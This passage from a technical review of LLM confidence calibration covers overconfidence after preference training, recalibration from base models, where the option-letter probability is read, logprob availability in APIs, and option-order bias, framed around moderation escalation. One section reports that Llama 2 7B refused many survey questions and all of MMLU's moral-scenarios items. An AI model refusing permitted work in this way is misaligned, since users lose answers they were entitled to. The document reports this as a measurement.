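| Format only | learn to produce the opening bracket of "(A)" | prefer "(A)" to "It's (A)", with the same letter |
| Choice only | learn the right letter | prefer the right letter to a wrong one, in the same format |
| Both | learn bracket and letter | prefer the right letter in the short format |

Llama 7B was trained with each scheme and then tested on MMLU, which does not involve matching words. After format training, the model started its replies with a bracket far more often, while its accuracy, confidence and calibration error stayed close to those of the base model with worked examples. All four schemes that trained the choice made the model overconfident, and choice training with DPO was the worst.

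A likely reason is that the training task is easy. The model can learn to match words almost perfectly, so training rewards probabilities close to 1, and the model then gives similar probabilities on exam questions, which it answers much less accurately. A company that wants a model to reply with a single letter could therefore try training it on the format tokens alone. But this evidence comes from one small 2023 model and an artificial task, and He and colleagues describe the schemes as only a proof of concept, since nobody knows how to separate answer from format so cleanly in ordinary conversations.

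### How far the scale stretches

Later measurements on option letters also show that preference training adds to overconfidence, though the overconfidence can begin before that stage. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The calibration error was 14.9% after supervised training, 25.1% after DPO, and 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

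*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller rise in Olmo2-7B on trivia questions with free-text answers, from 0.163 after supervised training to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. This fits the jump in near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues counted on similar questions in *The Alignment Paradox*.

Larger models have lower calibration error, but size doesn't eliminate it. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the calibration error of the tuned Qwen2.5 models on trivia fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion. When the corresponding base models scored the same answers, their error fell from 0.112 to 0.044.

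Differences between developers can be larger than that. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured the calibration of rescaled option-token probabilities from five post-trained models on four tasks with fixed options. Gemma-3-4B had calibration errors of 0.15 to 0.36, while GLM-4-9B had errors of only 0.02 to 0.09 without any correction. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a similar contrast on medical licensing questions. Among answers with an average probability of 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%. Preference training is therefore a reason to measure a model's calibration, but it doesn't reliably predict how well calibrated the model will be.

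### Borrowing the base model's doubts

If the base model was calibrated, it can serve as a reference for recalibrating the chat model. He et al. gave the base model five labelled questions per task as worked examples, then chose the temperature that brought the chat model's option probabilities closest to the base model's. Fitting the temperature directly to five labels is risky because a model that is right 70% of the time can easily get all five right, or only two. For Llama-2-Chat 70B, this use of the base model was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. Using $T = 2.5$ for every task was a strong alternative, but the best temperature differed a lot between tasks.

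The method works poorly when the two models disagree. Suppose the chat model picks A on a two-option question and the base model gives A only 0.3. Raising the temperature lowers the chat model's confidence in A towards 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match requires an infinite temperature. Each such question raises the fitted temperature, which makes the chat model underconfident on the other questions. In 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agree, which requires no labels. The table shows the average calibration error over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

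| Chat model | Uncorrected | Temperature from base model | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The labelled method did no better overall, probably because each subject had only a small set of labelled questions. The base model does not have to be the one the chat model was trained from. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's base model, so the researchers used Google's Gemma-3-12B instead, and GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Two other small base models did almost as well.

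The researchers also report that accuracy among answers above a fixed threshold improved at every threshold they tried. This helps anyone who sets a threshold by weighing wrong answers against deferrals, but it isn't evidence that the probabilities rank answers better, because raising the temperature also leaves fewer answers above the threshold.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, a follow-up by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), examines how the two models arrive at their answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated the option probabilities at each one. When Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version gave the same answer to an MMLU question, their probabilities stayed close through most of the layers, but the chat version ended up more confident. When their answers differed, the probabilities diverged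 sharply at some intermediate layer. Training seems mainly to have raised the model's confidence on questions where the two agreed, while on the others it changed the computation that leads to the answer.

Their repair takes both kinds of question into account when it chooses a temperature, and it comes close to what labels can achieve:

| Chat model | Uncorrected | Earlier method, agreed questions only | New method | Temperature from labels |
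|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The last column is probably the best evidence that overconfidence on lettered questions is mostly a matter of scale. With enough labels, one temperature per model removes between 78% and 86% of the calibration error, though in Gemma the worst confidence bin was still off by 18 percentage points. The new method also produces just one temperature, so it cannot restore low confidence to a doubtful answer that training has moved up the ranking.

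Tan and colleagues replaced the chat model's confidence in its answer with the probability that the base model assigned to that answer. This cut the calibration error on MMLU from 0.107 to 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.257 to 0.039 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.247 to 0.047 for Olmo2-7B.

To avoid running a second model every time, they also fitted a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities. Fitting the map requires questions but not their correct answers. The resulting calibration errors were 0.034, 0.089 and 0.053. If a linear map can recover most of the calibration, training cannot have erased the information behind it. The map also worked well on other sets of free-text questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a temperature fitted with labels on one set had a calibration error 0.089 higher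 on average when applied to another, while the linear map's error hardly changed.

All these methods depend on a well-calibrated base model, and the linear map also requires access to the chat model's internals. The methods may not suit models that reason in writing. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they studied.

### Repairing calibration with more training

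A company with a few thousand labelled questions can also train the model further. Xiao and colleagues did this with four chat models, using 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other exam sets, and compared it with fitting a temperature to labels. They tested both corrections on new questions from the three sets and on ARC-Challenge, a school science test they had not used for either correction. The table gives the calibration errors.

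| Model | Same sets: uncorrected | Temperature | Retrained | ARC: uncorrected | Temperature | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Retraining did best in every comparison on the familiar datasets. On ARC, adjusting the temperature worked slightly better for Vicuna and equally well for Llama, so it is a reasonable first choice for a team that would rather not alter the model.

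Training on option letters improved calibration here but caused overconfidence in the experiments of He and colleagues, probably because the questions differed in difficulty. The model keeps making mistakes on hard exam questions, and the training loss penalizes each confident mistake heavily. On the word-matching task, the model soon made almost no mistakes, so the loss rarely penalized its confidence.

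Xiao and colleagues also tested a stronger form of training, in which the model learned the text of the questions as well as the answers. Llama's accuracy on the familiar sets rose from 62% to 83%, but its calibration error was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after the lighter training. They argue that beyond a certain accuracy a model must lose some calibration, though they cannot predict where that point lies. On ARC, accuracy was 80% after either form of training.

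### What happens to the ranking

The repair studies mostly measured calibration error, which shows little about whether right answers still rank above wrong ones. Xie and colleagues measured both. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 35,000 examples, each with a different method. The first copy had supervised training on the right answers. The second used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers and rewards the right ones. The third used DPO, with the right answer preferred to a wrong one. The table averages their results over the four tasks with fixed options.

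| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 0.165 | 0.795 |
| Supervised | 88.7% | 0.022 | 0.857 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.5% | 0.139 | 0.778 |
| DPO | 87.5% | 0.120 | 0.791 |

Xie and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reinforcement learning and DPO make confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell under both methods, mainly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 1. The ranking on these tasks barely changed. Across all seven tasks in the study, DPO lowered the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.785, but much of that drop came from one task in which the model judged its own answers to maths problems.

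The starting point also limits what the experiment can show. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of the effect on its probabilities had probably occurred before the comparison began, and more of the same training could hardly make them more extreme. The reinforcement learning run used a penalty $\beta$ of 0.001. By the derivation above, a reward gap of 0.01 would add 10 to the log-odds at the optimum, turning an even choice into odds of about 22,000 to 1.

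Supervised training clearly improved both scale and ranking. Xie and colleagues credit the cross-entropy loss, but they tested the model on the same kinds of questions it had trained on. The supervised versions of Llama and Olmo, which had learned from general example replies, were already overconfident on exam and trivia questions. The loss seems to produce calibration on questions like those in the training data, as the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also predicts.

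The detailed results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, show how much order can survive in a badly stretched scale. Xie and colleagues sorted the untrained copy's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups:

| Group, from least confident | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 65% |
| 3 | 1.000 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.000 | 80% |
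| 5 | 1.000 | 88% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 92% |
| 7 | 1.000 | 96% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 98% |
| 9 | 1.000 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 99.7% |

About 16% of the answers were wrong. A threshold of 0.7 would send at most about 2% of the questions to a human, since the lowest group has an average confidence of 0.939. But sending the lowest three groups would catch roughly 69% of the mistakes. The confidences of groups 2 and 10 differ only after the third decimal place.

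A stretched scale also makes a threshold hard to adjust. In another test, the software looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its own trivia answer was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised training, the same change raised it from under 2% to 84%. For a moderation team using the original model, moving the threshold would hardly change the length of the review queue, so a fixed review budget would work better.

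Format uncertainty can worsen the ranking too, even in chat models. For Gemma-3-4B on BoolQ, the raw probability of the chosen answer had an AUROC of 0.457, worse than chance. Rescaling over the permitted answers raised it to 0.788. Averaged over the seven tasks, rescaling raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC from 0.538 to 0.748 but made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B. On BoolQ, it slightly worsened the ranking for Qwen3-30B. A poor ranking may therefore come from how the software reads the probabilities, which is much easier to fix than a fault in the model.

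Tan and colleagues' results suggest that training loses some of the ranking. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, calibration error was similar with a temperature fitted to labels (0.031) and with the base model's own probabilities (0.038). But the Brier score, which also rewards a good ranking, was better with the base model's probabilities (0.147) than with the temperature (0.202), so the base model's probabilities seem to separate right from wrong answers better. The size of this advantage is doubtful, because a different temperature, fitted on agreed questions, had a Brier score of 0.180. Two temperatures applied to the same probabilities should not differ that much when both leave so little calibration error, so the methods may have started from different confidence values.

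Stretching can also destroy the ranking by pushing probabilities so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. No temperature or fitted curve can break those ties, though storing log probabilities at full precision may separate a few of them.

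## Where in the reply the probability is read, with and without written reasoning

A model has no single probability for "A" on a given question. It computes new next-token probabilities at every position in its reply, and they depend on all the text before that position. The option-token probability therefore depends on where the software reads it. Four places are common:

| Position | Text just before it | What the probability reflects |
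|---|---|---|
| First token of a free reply | the question | which option, and whether the reply opens with a letter at all |
| After a forced prefix | "Answer: (", supplied by the software | which option, given that the reply must take this form |
| A field in structured output | `{"decision": "` | which option, given any fields already filled in |
| After written reasoning | the model's own argument | which option fits that argument |

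### The first token of a free reply

Reading the probability at the first token takes little compute because the software can stop the model after one step. This works well when the model opens with the option letter. Chat models sometimes open with "Sure" or "The" instead, and the software then compares the probabilities of letters that the model would rarely produce there.

Suppose a moderation model gives "A" (flag) a probability of 0.008 as the first token and "B" (do not flag) 0.002. The other 0.99 goes to ordinary words. The letter mass is 0.01, and the rescaled probability of A is 0.80. But suppose that of the replies opening with a word, only 30% go on to choose A. The overall chance that the model answers A is then

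$$0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.305.$$

The software reports 80% confidence in "flag", while the model would write "do not flag" about 70% of the time.

In general, let $m$ be the letter mass, $p$ the rescaled probability of A, and $q$ the share of the other replies that choose A. The overall chance of A is $mp + (1-m)q$, which differs from $p$ by $(1-m)(q-p)$. The difference can't exceed $1-m$. With a letter mass of 0.99, the rescaled probability is within 0.01 of the model's overall chance of choosing that option, but with a letter mass of 0.01 it could be almost anything. (The letter A has an extra problem, because it can also open a sentence such as "A careful reading suggests...".)

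Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first token and the full reply disagree. They prompted the models to give only a single letter. They then recorded which option letter had the highest first-token probability, let the model write its whole reply, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the reply. The table shows the results on MMLU.

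| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

On survey questions about public issues, disagreement in Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%, partly because the model refused to answer up to about half of them. One of the letters always had the highest first-token probability, even when the model refused. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. A moderation team would probably want a human to see any post that the model refuses to judge, but a rescaled first-token probability hides the refusal.

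Stricter instructions reduced the disagreement in five of the six models. Showing the models an example of the format often increased it. When the example ended with "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

In a follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested which reading is steadier when the wording of a question changes slightly. They made four versions of each MMLU question with typos and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all four agree. (This entropy uses base-2 logarithms.)

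| Model | Disagreement | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Swapping letters or words gave the same pattern. The written answer was clearly steadier than the first token in the three models where the two often disagree. In Mistral, which usually begins its reply with the letter, the written answer and the first token were about equally steady.

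Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% when scored by its first token and 50.8% when scored by its written answer. Most of its replies began by repeating "Answer:", so the option letter was the third token. Llama 2's replies began with a space, so the letter was the second. When the researchers read the tokens at those positions instead, the readings were slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers.

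These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones seem to follow the format much better. In the 2026 tests by Deußer and colleagues, letter mass was at least 0.93 on 99% of questions, so the rescaled probability was almost always within 0.07 of the model's overall chance of choosing that option. This evidence is indirect, because letter mass doesn't measure how often the first-token letter disagrees with the full reply, and it comes from only two models. A team can check directly by having its model answer a few hundred posts in full and comparing the replies with the first-token letters.

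### Forced prefixes and the space before the letter

Software can raise the total probability on the option letters by starting the reply with a prefix such as "Answer: (", which a letter naturally follows, and reading the probabilities for the next token. The prefix also prevents the model from refusing or asking for context, so the probability is for an answer the model might not have given without the prefix.

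The exact characters in the prefix determine which token has to be scored. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "D" and " D" (with a leading space) as unrelated tokens, numbered 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1. Ordinary text such as "Answer: D" ends with the token " D". But if the prompt already ends with a space, that space becomes its own token and the software has to score "D" instead. The model has probably seen a separate space token followed by "D" far less often in training.

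*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, scoring the letter together with its space raised the accuracy of every model, by up to 2.5 percentage points. That was enough to change the top model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On HellaSwag, the gain for Qwen 2.5 72B was more than 11 points. Calibration error fell in 12 of the 15 models on MMLU, but the size of the improvement varied a lot:

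| Model | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 3.9% | 4.9% |

The study recommends the joined token for all models, which seems right for accuracy. But the joined token improves calibration mostly in base models, and an overconfident chat model stays overconfident whichever token the software scores.

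With options in the form "(A)", joining the space still helped Llama 3.1 8B, reducing its calibration error from 1.9% to 1.1%. Numbered options don't offer this choice, because the model's tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and a "1". Anyone using this method should probably let the model complete the prefix freely on some test cases to see which token it produces, then score that token.

### A field in structured output

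Many applications ask for replies in a fixed data format, such as `{"decision": "A"}`, where the software can read the probability of the token inside the second pair of quotation marks. If the interface enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it, the option letters' probabilities may sum to 1 there by construction, which hides any uncertainty about the format and any tendency to refuse.

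If the template puts a "reason" field before the "decision" field, the model writes an argument first and the software reads the probability after that reasoning, whereas putting "decision" first gives the probability of a direct answer. A developer who swaps the two fields for tidiness could change every confidence value in the system without noticing. Labels such as "harassment_mild" and "harassment_severe" also cause a problem, because they start with the same token and the first token therefore can't distinguish them. Single-letter labels avoid this.

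### When the reasoning has already named the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of each answer letter depends on that reasoning. If the model has just written "so this is a real threat and breaks the rules", the letter for "flag" is almost certain to follow. Sampling several replies can therefore reveal doubt that the letter's probability in a single reply doesn't show.

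Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared two prompts on MMLU with seven models. One prompt asked for only the letter, in a short structured field. The other asked for at least three steps of reasoning before the same field. Every model gave its chosen option a higher probability after reasoning. The table shows the calibration errors on all questions and on only those where both prompts led to the same option.

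| Model | All questions: direct | With reasoning | Same option: direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

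The last two columns are the best evidence because they cover only questions where both prompts lead to the same option. Accuracy is identical on those questions, so only a change in confidence can change the calibration error, which rose in all seven models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the error over all questions still fell, probably because reasoning raised their accuracy more than their confidence.

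Fu and colleagues emphasise that confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Part of the difference may arise because right answers started closer to 1 and had less room to rise. They report no AUROC, so the study provides stronger evidence that confidence was inflated than that it became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The Brier score worsened in four models and improved in Gemma and the two OpenAI models.

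In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning made little difference to accuracy and often lowered it, yet the models still became more confident in their wrong answers. Moderation decisions are probably more like moral disputes than algebra. A company should check that reasoning improves its model's decisions before accepting the resulting change in the probabilities.

The letter's probability may keep a little information even then. In one of the study's examples, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave its letter 94%, while correct reasoning led to more than 99%. A threshold of 97% would have caught that mistake, but 90% would have been too low. In another example, though, a model was asked which option is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four as symptoms, yet it picked the right option with about 10 percentage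 points more confidence than when it had answered directly.

*Mind the Gap* also tested written reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, using the joined token. With reasoning, accuracy on MMLU rose from 63.9% to 70.1%, and calibration error rose from 0.5% to 3.8%.

Stated confidence, by contrast, seems to improve when models reason in writing. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with models that do not reason at length in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. The reasoning models expressed better-calibrated confidence in 33 of 36 settings, and their calibration improved as their reasoning went on. This fits Kumaran's finding that the option-token probability loses its advantage over verbalized confidence when models reason in writing.

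### Averaging over the whole reply

If the uncertainty is in the reasoning, the software could measure it there. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, averaging token probabilities over the final answer alone and over the whole reply. The answers were numbers, so their probabilities are not option-token probabilities, but the answers also came after written reasoning.

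| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Calibration error, answer tokens | Calibration error, whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |

For Qwen, the calibration error of the answer tokens equals the error rate on both sets, 4.2% and 19.0%. That happens when nearly every answer, right or wrong, has a probability of 1. The whole-reply average had a lower calibration error than the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and problem set.

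But the low figures for the whole reply are partly luck. On GSM8K, Llama's average confidence must have been between 0.77 and 0.88, because it can't differ from the accuracy by more than the calibration error. On GSMHard, where the model was right only 35% of the time, the average was about 0.81 if the model was overconfident throughout. So its confidence hardly changed on a much harder set of problems, and the GSM8K result looks good mainly because accuracy there happened to be near the usual level of the token probabilities. Within a set, the probabilities do carry some signal. On GSM8K, Llama's running averages for right and wrong replies started at about the same level and diverged as the replies went on.

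Ma and colleagues also corrected the answer-token probabilities using labelled problems. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, and it cut Llama's error on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. About 50 labelled examples gave most of the gain. But the curve cannot rank answers when nearly all of them have a confidence of 1, as with Qwen.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked afterwards whether its answer was true. It was much better calibrated than the answer-token probabilities in the two Llama models and about the same in the two Qwen models and a DeepSeek model. Adding the question directly after the reply, instead of sending everything again, cut the extra tokens to process by 88% and left calibration about as good.

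Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, had the lowest errors on GSMHard. It runs the answer tokens through the model about five extra times with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the probabilities change. This requires access to the model's weights and a setting chosen separately for each model and problem set.

### Before, during and after the reasoning

How a model learned to reason also affects where its confidence is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of maths problems. The first copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger teacher model. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at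 each token.

Their confidence score at a position is the average of $-\ln p$ over the $k$ most probable next tokens. The score rises with certainty because a very probable top token leaves little probability for the others, and $-\ln p$ is large for improbable tokens. With $k=2$, an even split gives 0.69, while probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97.

The researchers checked whether this score, read before any reasoning, predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many sampled solutions. After the reasoning, they averaged the score over each solution and took a new vote among the most confident tenth of solutions. The table averages results over four sets of competition and school problems.

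| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.320, which is worse than chance, because it tended to be more certain on problems it later failed. A team could reverse the ranking and get 0.68, but it would need labelled cases to know to do so. After reasoning, the same model had the most useful confidence. Keeping its most confident solutions raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while the same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the supervised and distilled copies.

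Confidence during the reasoning explains some of this. In the supervised copy, confidence was higher in right solutions than in wrong ones nearly all the way through. Stopping solutions when their confidence dipped raised that copy's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition set, from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. In the copy trained by reinforcement learning, right and wrong solutions had similar confidence at first and then separated quickly, apparently once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled copy, the order reversed partway through, and confidence was higher in wrong solutions in the later part of the reasoning.

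Li and colleagues then used confidence only from the part of the reasoning where it had been reliable. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, this was the last 40%, and voting among its most confident 5% of solutions reached 63.5%. They define position as a share of the solution's total length, which isn't known until the model finishes writing, so the method is easier to apply to finished solutions than to use for stopping early. They also chose the useful parts by looking at AIME 2024, one of the four test sets.

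All of this evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on maths, with a score that is not an option-token probability. It is still a reason not to choose where to read the probability on principle alone. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the probability of a letter requested before the reasoning might rank cases badly, even if asking for the letter first seems likely to avoid inflated confidence.

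### Which commercial interfaces return the probabilities

A company that runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities at any of these positions. Customers of closed models can see only what the provider returns, usually called "logprobs" (log probabilities).

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of late November 2026, tells developers to remove all requests for log probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they offer no option-token probabilities. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

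Even where an interface supports log probabilities, they may be incomplete. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned the five most probable tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave errors when asked for more than one, though a later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 succeeded. With only the chosen token's probability, the software can't rescale the options' probabilities to sum to 1. This matters little when there are two options and their letters together hold nearly all the probability, because the other option's probability is then close to 1 minus the chosen one's. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reported in January 2026 that the log probabilities came back empty whenever structured output was on.

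Google announced log probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*) but has since moved to withdraw them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that this is intended and that "3.X models" no longer return them. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message that supports this. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and these do not mention Gemini 4.

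Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software library. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the field empty. It returns no error, so a program that treats missing confidence as high would never escalate anything. Each request returns only one reply, so measuring agreement between sampled replies takes repeated requests. Recent Claude models also reject temperatures below 1 on this route, which suits sampling because a lower temperature would make the replies agree more often than the model's own probabilities imply.

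Hu's *Safety-Flag* benchmark also includes a commercial model that hides its probabilities. The specialised decision models that Munot tested do return them.

With OpenAI's smaller models, a company can make two requests for each post, one with reasoning off to get a probability and one with reasoning on to get the answer. The probability applies to the answer given without reasoning. If the two answers differ, the probability is weak evidence about the answer the company is about to act on, and the post should probably go to a human.

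## How the order and labels of the options move the probabilities

Even with reasoning switched off, an option-token probability depends on how the prompt lists the options. Suppose a model gives "flag" a probability of 0.80 when a moderation prompt offers "(A) flag" and "(B) do not flag", but only 0.35 for the same post when the prompt offers "(A) do not flag" and "(B) flag".

At a threshold of 0.7, the software flags the post without review when "flag" is option A, because the model gives "flag" a probability of 0.8. When "flag" is option B, the model's answer becomes "do not flag" at 0.65, so the post goes to a human. The average probability of "flag" over the two orders is 0.575. With the earlier costs of 10 for an error and 3 for a review, acting on that average has an expected cost of 4.25. This is more than the cost of a review, so the post should be escalated even though it passed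 the threshold in the first order.

### Letters and positions

The model may favour the letter A wherever it appears, which is label bias, or favour whichever option comes first, which is position bias. Swapping the options changes both the letter and the position of "flag", so it can't distinguish the two biases. Separating them requires prompts in which the letters are out of order. In the table, $c$ is the log-odds of "flag" from the content alone, $l$ is the shift from being labelled A, and $s$ is the shift from coming first.

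| Prompt | Log-odds of "flag" |
|---|---|
| (A) flag, (B) do not flag | $c + l + s$ |
| (A) do not flag, (B) flag | $c - l - s$ |
| (B) flag, (A) do not flag | $c - l + s$ |
| (B) do not flag, (A) flag | $c + l - s$ |

The readings of 0.80 and 0.35 give $c = 0.38$ and $l + s = 1.00$. If the prompt in the third row gave "flag" a probability of 0.40, then $l$ would be about 0.90 and $s$ about 0.11, so nearly all the bias would come from the letter.

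In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model using the order of options that most helped or most hurt the model on each question. Accuracy differed by about 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orders. This is a worst case, since choosing the orders requires knowing the right answers. They attributed the effect to the model being uncertain between its top choices, which lets the order influence its answer.

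A few weeks later, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate letter bias from position bias in 20 models. Moving every correct answer to A raised one Llama model's accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with the letters shuffled among the positions, and 1.0 with no letters. So in that model the letters mattered far more than the positions.

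Position bias was still pronounced in some of the other models. Using different labels, such as 1 to 4, didn't reliably reduce it, and neither did telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, and it also removes the token whose probability the software needs.

For escalation, it rarely matters which bias is responsible, because averaging the first two rows of the table cancels both. Changing the letters but leaving the options in place cancels only the label bias. (Hu's *Safety-Flag* benchmark for moderators includes a label-swap test.) Neither method removes a general tendency to flag, such as one from preference training. That tendency is tied to the word "flag" regardless of its letter or position, so it stays in $c$.

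### Why averaging over positions can cancel the bias

If $S$ is a set of orders and $\ell_\pi(o)$ is the letter that option $o$ carries in order $\pi$, the averaged probability is

$$\tilde P(o) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\pi \in S} P\bigl(\ell_\pi(o) \mid \pi\bigr).$$

Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120, so most researchers use only the cyclic ones. With four options, these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put each option in each position once.

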